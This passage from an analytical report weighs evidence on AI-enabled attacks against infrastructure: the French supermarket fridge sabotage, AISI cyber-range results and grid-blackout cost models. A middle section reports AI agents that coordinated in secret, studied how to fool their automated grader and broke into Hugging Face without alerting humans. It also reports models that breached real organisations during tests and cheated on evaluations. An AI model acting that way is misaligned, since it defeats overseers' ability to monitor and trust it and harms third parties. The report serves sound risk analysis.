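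The case for AI use in the British attack is weaker still. The Telegraph reported on 22 August that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a power plant in July and that it had shut down for four days without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. The public does not know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a company that sells security for industrial equipment, told Sabin that he had "medium confidence" that the same actor attacked the British plant and the American water systems. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter attributed this view to "experts" who thought a common actor reasonably likely, under a statement that Iranian hackers were suspected of using AI in both countries. Sabin's article contains no evidence that anyone used AI against the British plant. The suspicion depends on guessing that the scripts in the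 August warning were linked to the water attacks, that the same actor attacked the British plant, and that it used AI there too.

The best-documented case of sabotage took place in France on the night of 11 October 2026, when attackers took control of refrigeration systems at about 700 food businesses and set off long defrost cycles. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (The Korea Times, 2026), which gives the total number of supermarkets in France as 10,000. Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, adds that the same hackers simultaneously targeted equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, causing moderate disruption.

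Most shops recovered quickly, which kept losses modest. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that one manager in Normandy threw away €3,000 worth of food and had his equipment running again later that day. Disrupting a company's ordering and sales systems for months can cost far more than overheating hundreds of freezers for a night. The article also mentions the 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, reportedly an extortion attempt, which contributed to an estimated £300 million fall in its operating profit.

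On 9 November the French government blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard that also operates as CyberAv3ngers. Investigators had found traces of Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. They also found that the attackers had used the same infrastructure to scout other industrial equipment, and a propaganda channel tied to the unit had publicised the attack from 13 October, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026). An impostor could easily plant Farsi text but would find it much harder to use infrastructure from an earlier Iranian operation. France's intelligence services took part in the investigation and may know more than they published. Iran denies involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. Buzzarena's *On sait qui a piraté les congélateurs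 des supermarchés en France* had earlier reported that two pro-Russian groups claimed the attack. If they did, the French finding suggests that such claims are unreliable.

No investigator has confirmed that the attackers used AI. UA.News reported in *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets* that specialists thought traditional methods most likely, because the attackers exploited devices that did not need to be on the internet. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, blamed weak passwords and other basic failings.

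The French attackers reached 700 sites in one night, and nobody has shown that they needed AI to do it. Many of the shops used the same few models of controller, so a method that worked on one would work on many. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that AI makes small utilities attractive targets because it can automate much of the work and attack many in parallel, while a human team would gain little from attacking thousands of small water systems one by one. AI may matter more where, unlike in the French attack, each site has different equipment.

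A second wave on 2 November reached at least 11 European countries, and those affected included British meat suppliers and sites of the French blood service, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). Defenders stopped the attack on the blood banks before it damaged any blood products. France's attribution does not cover this wave. Experts in The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) saw no evidence of AI. Nearly 5,000 Danfoss refrigeration systems were still online the week before the second wave, according to a count in Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*.

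Similar sabotage was already possible without AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Evolving Cybersecurity Challenge for Critical Infrastructure* reports that the people who opened the Norwegian dam's valve in April 2025 got in through a weakly protected control panel on the internet. In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers took over a controller that still had its factory password at a Pennsylvania water station.

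### Why AI use is hard to prove

Investigators normally see the effects of an attack and some of the code, but they don't see the attacker working. They can prove that AI was involved if the company that runs the model finds the attacker in its records, as Anthropic did, or if they recover material from the attacker that shows a model was used. Neither is likely when the attacker runs a downloadable model on private computers. The style of the code may be a hint, but programmers can edit AI-written code, and many people now use AI to write code for harmless purposes.

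Finding no signs of AI is therefore only weak evidence that attackers didn't use it. If an analyst starts with even odds that the French attackers used AI, and assumes that AI-assisted attackers leave recognisable traces in only one case in five, finding no traces lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%. Nobody has confirmed AI use in the French case, but that is nearly as compatible with some use of AI as with none.

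Showing that AI could have done the work also does little to prove that it did. The security company Claroty said it reproduced the original flaws in Danfoss equipment in 28 minutes for $6. UA.News presents this result alongside the warning that AI may make attacks faster and cheaper, but an attacker who can log in with a weak password does not need to find a flaw. According to the French investigation, Shahid Kaveh had also possessed scripts for controlling Siemens and Rockwell equipment since June 2024, more than two years before the American warning about AI-generated scripts.

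Even proof that attackers used AI would not show how much it helped them. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers had been used to ask ChatGPT about industrial controllers, and judged that the answers gave the users little they could not have got from public sources. Analysts cannot measure AI's effect directly from real attacks, because there is no control group.

### When developers' own agents attacked real systems

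AI agents themselves carried out the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it meant to be closed off. The agents found a way to message one another, used it to share methods of getting answers that the testers had not intended, and began studying how to fool the automated system that graded them. They broke into Hugging Face in search of information about that system. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of two reports on the breach, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers from the independent groups METR and Redwood Research.

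The agents divided the work into eight streams, and one assigned tasks to others to avoid duplication. Some wrote that their testers had not intended an attack on Hugging Face. A few of these agents stayed out of the attack and others joined after their peers urged them to, but none alerted a human.

Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. During a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A student in Texas caught the attempt but thought the agent was a person.

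The Hugging Face breach is harder to dismiss as contrived than the earlier experiments on uncontrolled agents, because the victim was a real company and the agents chose the target themselves. But OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks, and an agent asked to book flights or balance accounts might never try anything similar. The harm was also far from catastrophic, and the agents were running on computers that OpenAI could switch off. To cause a civilisation-scale disaster, agents would probably have to keep going after people tried to stop them and do damage that outlasted the attack.

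Efforts to defend against AI may also contribute to accidents. New models find software flaws faster, so administrators have to make more repairs in less time. US officials have linked hurried updates to recent outages at Microsoft, in American air traffic and on an internal National Security Agency network, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, Adevărul's Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis. These outages did not involve an attack, and none of the catalogues of scenarios includes such cases.

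### How worried the experts are

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told the Financial Times that talk of AI acting entirely on its own can distract from attacks that are already happening. He said the threat is less severe than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. He expects attacks on operational technology to kill people. Russian hackers, for example, have collected years of data from operations such as the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, and Lee thinks AI will help them use it to attack on a larger scale.

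The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 1,500 cyber-extortion incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of these involved AI, but the company's research head, Charl van der Walt, said that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack coordinated by AI. From 2020 to 2025, the number of incidents grew by an average of about 36% a year. If the 2026 pace continues, the year's total will be about 10,000, an increase of 41%. That is slightly faster than the earlier average, but much slower than one would expect if AI had suddenly removed the need for skilled criminals. However, because extortion is done for profit, its growth may be a poor guide to what states are preparing.

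Others expect much worse, and soon. Rahul Powar, who runs the security company Red Sift, said in response to the Mexican case that AI tools were "lowering the barrier to entry almost to zero". The Center for AI Safety argues that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a new superweapon, with effects comparable to those of nuclear weapons, and might be easier to acquire. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says his reasonable worst case is an AI-assisted attack that accidentally escapes control and spreads like a much stronger version of the 2017 malware WannaCry or NotPetya. He thinks it would probably not be fully automated.

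Powar's claim goes further than the case that prompted it, because the Monterrey intruder failed at the barrier that mattered most. Past attacks cannot refute the prediction of a superweapon, which is about AI systems that do not yet exist in that form. They do show where it needs support, because attackers repeatedly got into poorly protected equipment, with or without AI, but the effects lasted for hours or, in the British case, four days. Better AI will make lasting outages much more common if getting in is the hard part of causing them. But if the hard part is causing damage that operators cannot quickly repair, hundreds of easy break-ins are little evidence of how close anyone is to a catastrophe.

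### What an incident record leaves out

States keep their most valuable access hidden. Hammer recounts in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that in February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. A list of attacks with visible effects would have omitted it throughout that time. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop WannaCry, likewise says that outsiders see only the tools that China, Russia and the United States use, which may not be all they have. A year without a large outage may therefore mean that states cannot cause one, or only that they have had no reason to.

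Many incidents go unreported, sometimes because the victims don't recognise them. The manager in Normandy first took the rising temperatures for a fault in his own shop, and learned otherwise because hundreds of other shops had the same fault that morning. An attack on a single site might have passed for a breakdown. In the United States, freezers failed at military bases in August 2026, but Reuters did not report until late October that the Pentagon was treating this as a suspected hack. The British power plant's shutdown became public only when a newspaper reported it a month later. Companies may also keep quiet to protect their reputations, and AI developers have similar reasons to say little about accidents in their own tests.

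A short record also provides little evidence about rare events. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 5% a year and another puts it at 0.5%. The first estimate implies about a 90% chance of two consecutive years without a catastrophe, and the second implies about a 99% chance. Two such years would favour the second estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Reaching a ratio of 10 would take about 50 years without a catastrophe, and AI would change in that time.

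## Tests of how well AI systems attack networks

Real attacks have no control group, so researchers also test AI models directly, on networks they build for the purpose. They can repeat the same attack many times, change the model or its budget, and read a log of everything the model tried. These tests are less realistic than real attacks, and some are much less realistic than others.

### How a test runs

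In a *red-team test*, friendly testers play the attacker or have an AI model do so. The simplest version for AI is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A real intruder has to combine dozens of such steps across many machines. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of computers, services and weaknesses in which a model can attempt a whole attack. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and took little account of defenders.

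Testers give the model a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. They usually give it a foothold inside the network, so the test begins after the break-in. A program called a scaffold lets the model run commands and read the results. The testers set a budget in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and then let the model work without human help. They repeat the run from the start, often ten times, and record how many runs reached the goal and how many steps the average run completed.

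Evaluators have to read the logs for cheating, which AISI has found in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test may not have the skill the test was meant to measure. Deciding whether to allow internet access is also difficult. A human attacker would have it, so AISI turned it on for the test in which an agent tried to tamper with a public software project.

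Step counts can mislead because some steps are much harder than others. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on models released up to February 2026, describes a run that completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) in an attack on a simulated company. Those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours AISI estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack. The remaining ten steps would each take the expert about three times as long, on average, as the completed ones. AISI gave 20 hours for the whole attack in later posts, so the human times are also rough.

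### From two steps to a complete attack

On that 32-step range, called The Last Ones, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8 with the same budget. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. With 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

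The rise from three successes to six, in only ten attempts each, is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would put the newer one at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. The rise from fewer than two steps to complete attacks is very strong evidence of improvement.

Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Developers of downloadable models cannot watch for misuse or cut off an attacker. AISI found that two other recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

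AISI tracks the pace of progress with a separate set of shorter exercises. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives this "time horizon" as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost 6 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

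AISI cannot measure the limit of Mythos Preview's ability because it is running out of hard exercises. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The results would look the same whether the longest exercise it could complete would take an expert 15 hours or 150. AISI also warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

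### A network with no planted way in

AISI's designers built weaknesses into The Last Ones, so they knew an attack could succeed. They planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy, their hardest range so far, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. They spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

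In AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation, models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to take administrative control of the research systems. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had done so in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

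The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both are within the $1,000 budget of a lone hobbyist on RAND's scale. But a hobbyist could not buy the same service, because AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. The NCSC expects downloadable models of similar ability to be released during 2027, which would remove much of that obstacle.

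A router error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Automated protection was running, but nobody responded to alarms, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result does not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation. However, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own. He noted that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

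### Tests on industrial systems

Zero Energy and The Last Ones simulate office networks. Cooling Tower, AISI's range for operational technology, requires a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The best models of early 2026 completed fewer than two steps on average. Mythos Preview failed to finish the attack in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

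The American contractor Booz Allen used real equipment to build an isolated copy of a factory network in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices including controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models received only a bare outline of the network and met all eight attack objectives, including moving the arm. A person had to approve any physical action. In one run, a model got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Security tools slowed the models or flagged their activity, but the models often found another way.

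This is the best evidence so far that models can operate industrial equipment they have not seen before. But a list of objectives met does not show how often a model would meet them again. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, designed both the factory and the objectives, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of a narrower skill, planning attacks on systems such as water treatment plants and electricity networks. It tested ten models, which it did not name. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions available and the objective. The model had to arrange the actions into a plan, which Frenos then tested in a simulation rather than on a real utility.

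Of the study's 16,980 tests, Yeni Şafak reports that 13,884 were individual decisions and 576 were simulated runs. The headline result comes from the other 2,520, in which a model had to produce a complete plan. Three leading models succeeded in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered leading succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%, less than the best foreign downloadable model, at 36.2%. The best American downloadable model scored 5.2%.

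The leading models may differ much less in underlying skill than the very large gap in their results suggests, because one bad step can ruin a plan. If every plan has ten steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will produce a working plan about 90% of the time, while one that gets each step right 89% of the time will succeed only about 31% of the time. A modest improvement in skill could therefore suddenly make an unreliable planner reliable.

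Frenos sells security, so it stands to gain if its findings alarm utilities, but it acknowledged the study's limits. The models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, and Frenos said its tests did not show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

### From a high score to a real outage

The table compares the tests on four conditions that an attacker would face in causing a large outage.

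| Test | Active defenders | Real equipment | Many targets at once | Effect had to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No | No | No; one company | No |
| Cooling Tower | No | No | No; one industrial system | No |
| Zero Energy | Automated protection only | No | No; one company | No |
| Booz Allen | Security tools; no response team reported | Yes | No; many devices in one plant | No |
| Frenos | None reported | No | No; one objective per plan | No |

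Suppose a group uses one of Frenos's best models to plan an attack that would cut off a region's water for a week. The group first has to obtain what Frenos supplied, namely accurate information about the target and a way in. It then has to get from the office network to the controls, which the Monterrey intruder failed to do. The Booz Allen and Cooling Tower results suggest that this step is getting easier, and there is hardly any barrier where controllers are directly on the internet, as many of those in the August 2026 Siemens warning are.

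Defenders may notice an attack by AI. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that AI agents left warning signs when they faced defences, and that their results varied widely from run to run. It dates from June, before the Astra models. The NCSC says attacks by the newest models would still be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. A water company that checks its alarms the next morning would be far too late to stop an intruder as fast as the one in Booz Allen's laboratory.

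An intruder who reaches a controller still has to know how to break the machinery it controls. In a review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, the security company Kaspersky described many attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). One intruder who understood the machinery destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The developers of malware aimed at Israeli water plants never finished the part that would have done the damage. An AI model may be able to supply the missing knowledge. A model in Booz Allen's laboratory recognised an electrical protection device as critical to safety without any guidance on industrial systems. But none of the tests in the table required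 a model to cause damage that operators could not quickly repair.

The group also has to succeed at many sites. If it attacks 50 and has a 90% chance at each, it can expect to succeed at 45. But if each attempt also has an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who warns the other operators, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The group can make warnings less useful by striking every site at once, as the attackers did in France, but it then has to prepare all the attacks in advance and keep them hidden. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* identifies this kind of operational capacity, rather than any single technical step, as the main constraint on a catastrophic grid attack.

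The outage then has to last. A test ends when the model reaches its goal, but in a real attack, operators would just be starting to respond at that point. They can run some equipment by hand, shut the attacker out and bring in spare parts. To keep the water off for a week, the group would have to do damage that takes a week to repair, or keep getting back in.

### Why tests may also understate the danger

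A well-funded team might get much more out of a model than the testers did. In AISI's paper on multi-step attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A larger budget takes money but no particular skill. Frenos used a fairly simple scaffold, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have helped the models, Sabin reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026). A human expert could also steer a model away from dead ends. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

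Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts, as the newer Mythos Preview does on Cooling Tower, has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This matters most when failures go unnoticed, or when the attacker would accept any one of ten utilities as a target. A criminal looking for someone to extort may therefore be able to use a model whose success rate seems too low for a planned military strike.

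Tests on simulated software may also lead people to underestimate what AI systems can do to real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and produced a working exploit. Irregular is disclosing such flaws to the people who can fix them, but an attacker would keep them secret.

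None of these tests directly measures uplift, which is how much an AI model helps a human attacker, because in each one the model works largely on its own. AISI did not measure the uplift that the Astra models could give on Zero Energy. That would require teams of similar skill to attack the same range with and without the AI model, and the result would probably differ between actor tiers. Until someone runs that experiment, analysts who use range scores in a risk model have to estimate uplift by judgement.

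## Models of a large attack on the electricity grid

The electricity grid is the obvious system to model when studying infrastructure outages, because so much else depends on it. Water utilities need power for their pumps, shops need it to take card payments, and mobile phone masts run out of backup power within hours. Tests on cyber ranges stop when the attacker reaches the controls, whereas the grid models estimate how many sites an attacker would have to disable, how long the power would stay off and what that would cost.

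### How a grid fails and recovers

Power stations feed electricity into high-voltage lines, and substations lower the voltage for local networks. Most grids can store only a small share of the electricity they carry, so operators have to keep supply equal to demand every second. In the United States, a balanced grid runs at 60 cycles per second. When a large power station fails, the frequency drops, and other stations have to produce more almost immediately to stop the fall.

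Operators prepare for such failures by running some generators below full output, keeping others ready to start within the hour, and planning the network to survive the loss of any single large component. These measures may not be enough when several components fail together. Automatic switches called protective relays disconnect generators and lines before they overheat or break, but each disconnection shifts load to the remaining equipment, where more relays may trip. This chain reaction, called a *cascading blackout*, can cross several states in minutes.

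Because the relays disconnect equipment before it breaks, engineers can usually restart the power stations in sequence and reconnect customers in blocks. When power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators restored nearly all of it by the next morning. Replacing broken equipment takes far longer. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take years to arrive, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security.

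Widespread physical damage from storms can make power outages last for weeks or months. Outages in Texas after Hurricane Ike in 2008 lasted up to 19 days. Parts of Puerto Rico had no electricity for months after Hurricane Maria in 2017, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*. A cyberattack can't bring down thousands of poles, so attackers would need another way to prolong an outage.

### The "Business Blackout" scenario

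The most influential early model is *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In its scenario, a group that investigators never identify hires programmers to plant malware in the control rooms of power stations in the northeastern United States. The attackers get into more than 100 sites, although protective relays would stop the attack at 57% of them. They wait for months, then damage 50 generators on a July day. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington DC, leaves 93 million people without power and halts businesses that produce almost a third of the country's output.

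The researchers modelled three variants:

| Variant | Generators damaged | Time until 90% have power | Average time without power | Direct losses to customers | Lost US output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

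The direct losses are the estimated amount of electricity each sector would go without, multiplied by what a missing kilowatt-hour costs that sector. In the mildest variant, shops and wholesalers go without 387 million kilowatt-hours at about $37 each, or about $14 billion. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) takes these unit costs from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, and they apply to a 48-hour outage. The cost per hour falls as an outage goes on, so using the 48-hour figure for weeks without power probably overstates the direct losses.

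The five-year figures are more speculative. The researchers assumed that consumption and labour productivity would halve in the affected regions while the power was off. In the mildest variant, this lowers the national figures for both by 0.61% for one quarter. That share of a quarter's US output was worth less than $30 billion at the time, so most of the $243 billion must come from other assumptions, such as a halt to the regions' exports and a 5% fall in market confidence, and from the economy's slow recovery after the power returns.

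Lloyd's also attributes much of the delay in restoring power to caution, assuming that utilities would leave undamaged generators switched off until they knew what had destroyed the others. Those generators could supply a lot of power. The two affected grid regions had a peak demand of about 190,000 megawatts and an average demand of about 109,000. Lloyd's calculated that attackers would have to remove more than 18,000 megawatts of generation at a busy time to start a cascade. Even if the regions had only just enough capacity for the peak, about 170,000 megawatts would remain, which would be tight on a hot afternoon but ample on most nights. It is believable that utilities would hold this capacity back for a few days, but harder to believe that they would do so for several weeks while 93 million people waited for power.

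Lloyd's describes the scenario as improbable, but puts it within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to survive. The outage records in the appendix are too unreliable to support that figure. They list a July 2012 thunderstorm as removing 330,000 megawatts from one of the two regions, far more than both regions' combined peak demand, and cutting off 153 million customers in an area with fewer than 93 million people. Someone may have entered kilowatts as megawatts. From these records the researchers calculated a 1-in-200-year loss of 431,000 megawatts, more than twice the two regions' combined peak demand. Even accurate records would consist mostly of storms, whose damage isn't targeted as an attack's would be.

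### What $100 billion of damage would take

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, starts with $100 billion in damage and works backwards to an attack that could cause it, a blackout that affects about 100 million people for roughly a week. The damage works out at about $143 per person per day.

Other blackouts offer a check on this figure. In 2003 an accidental cascade of failures cut off power to 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion and lasted four days, though that was the longest wait and most people got their power back much sooner.

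| Blackout | People | Average time without power | Loss | Loss per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | 7 days | $100 billion | $143 |
| Lloyd's middle variant, direct losses | 93 million | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $173 |
| Lloyd's middle variant, five-year output | 93 million | 8.1 days | $544 billion | $724 |
| 2003, if everyone waited four days | 50 million | 4 days | $4–10 billion | $20–50 |
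| 2003, if the average wait was one day | 50 million | 1 day | $4–10 billion | $80–200 |

GovAI's figure is close to Lloyd's direct losses and falls within the more realistic range for 2003, before adjusting for inflation. At the daily cost implied by Lloyd's five-year losses, losses from a blackout affecting 100 million people would pass $100 billion on the second day. The same attack can therefore fall above or below a threshold depending on whether an analyst counts losses from the economy's slow recovery. A safety framework that sets a threshold in dollars should specify which losses it includes.

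Lloyd's cites an estimate that ordinary power interruptions cost the United States about $96 billion a year, with a range of $36 billion to $156 billion. Two-thirds of that comes from interruptions of five minutes or less. A $100 billion attack would cost about as much in a week as ordinary interruptions do in a year. It would be a national disaster, but only a hundredth of the highest level on the ladder of harm.

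GovAI says its scenario involves about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. This can be checked against the attack on Ukraine in December 2015, the first confirmed blackout caused by hackers. Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, report that the attack cut off up to 225,000 customers of three regional companies for roughly three hours. The attackers got in through emails, moved from the office networks to the control systems, and disconnected substations. They also tried to wipe the operators' computers to slow the recovery. Crews restored power largely by switching to manual control.

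A customer is usually a household. At 2.5 people each, the attack caused about 1.7 million person-hours of lost electricity (562,500 people × 3 hours). GovAI's scenario involves 16.8 billion (100 million people × 168 hours), about 10,000 times as many, so the claim holds. To match that scenario, the outage would have to reach about 180 times as many people and last 56 times as long. Progress on one may do little for the other. An attacker who learns to break into utilities faster can black out more people, but to prolong the outage they still have to stop crews from turning the power back on.

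### Why coordination is the main limit

GovAI considers two ways to cause an outage on this scale. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascading blackout and then stop operators from ending it.

Damage to equipment takes longer to repair, but Lloyd's explains why it is hard to cause widely. Many companies run the American grid, with different generators, software and safety systems, so a weakness at one plant may not exist at the next. The damage would also have to happen almost everywhere at once, because if generators failed one by one over several days, operators would notice after two or three and take the rest safely offline. Most of the damaged generators would be repairable.

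Starting a cascade may take fewer targets. Knake mentions a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers causes widespread outages. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University attribute the wide variation in such estimates to outdated or artificial models of the grid, different ways of simulating reserves, and untested assumptions about attackers. Most studies also examine a grid in normal conditions rather than one already under strain, when a small attack might do more damage. But because a cascade leaves most equipment intact, attackers who wanted to keep the power off for a week would have to stay inside many control systems while engineers searched for them, or frighten utilities into waiting to restore power, as in Lloyd's scenario.

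GovAI concludes that the main limit on both routes is the capacity to apply many different skills to dozens to hundreds of targets. If, to take an invented example, five specialists needed two months to prepare an attack on one site, 100 sites would take 1,000 person-months. That is just within reach of an OC4 operation on RAND's scale, which has 100 people for a year. An OC3 group, with ten people for six months, has only 60 person-months, so AI would have to do about 94% of the work. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Those tasks were easier, and a small group lacks more than labour, but the comparison suggests that the gap between the tiers could close faster than headcounts imply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also divided an attack among hundreds of copies, but they targeted only one company and did not need to stay hidden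 for months.

### The case for a $10 billion threshold

AI developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs expensive safeguards. GovAI concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor choice of threshold. A model that could guide low-skilled attackers through one would probably also pose more serious risks in other fields, so developers should not wait for this capability before acting. If the model instead helped leading states, its effect on risk would be unclear, because they may already be able to carry out the attack and have strong reasons not to.

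GovAI thinks attacks that do $10 billion of damage are qualitatively easier, and that this level may be a more useful threshold. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion is equivalent to 10 million people losing power for a week, or 35 million for two days. The 2003 blackout, which was an accident, came close to or reached this scale with operators restoring power at their normal pace. An attacker aiming for $10 billion might therefore need only to start a large cascade, without having to keep the power off afterwards. The attack would still have to cause about 1,000 times the disruption of the 2015 attack.

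Some states may prefer attacks below either threshold. Murray and colleagues model an OC4 group that wants to be able to black out about a million customers of a large American utility in a future crisis. It aims to cause billions of dollars in losses, but not enough harm to make retaliation certain. Assuming 2.5 people per customer and GovAI's cost per day, such an outage would do about $360 million of damage a day and take almost three days to reach $1 billion. A developer that watched only for $100 billion attacks would miss this plan.

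Developers would cross a lower threshold sooner and might restrict models that defenders also need, to protect against an event the United States has already lived through. GovAI's point about other fields is also weaker than the rest of its argument, because it depends on AI's abilities rising roughly together. Hacking is easier to practise on a computer than laboratory work is, so a model could become very good at hacking long before it became very good at laboratory work. Even then, the $10 billion threshold would give the earlier warning.

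### Who has the means, and who has the will

The belief that leading states could attack the grid predates today's AI. Knake cites 2014 testimony by the director of the National Security Agency that China and a few other countries could probably shut down the American power grid. Krejsa (2025) told Congress that China's intrusions were meant to hinder American military operations abroad and cause chaos at home during a conflict. The United States reportedly made its own plans, known as Nitro Zeus, to disable parts of Iran's grid if nuclear talks failed. But *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the United States had still avoided a large-scale breach in March 2026, when a senior energy official warned that its grid was becoming more exposed as it expanded to supply AI.

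Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for restraint. Knake expects that after a large blackout the American public would demand a forceful response, and that the United States would be more likely to use conventional military force than a cyberattack. He also thinks investigators would be confident within weeks about who was responsible, whereas in Lloyd's scenario they never find out. An attacker who expected to stay anonymous would have much less to fear, so the two studies imply quite different levels of restraint.

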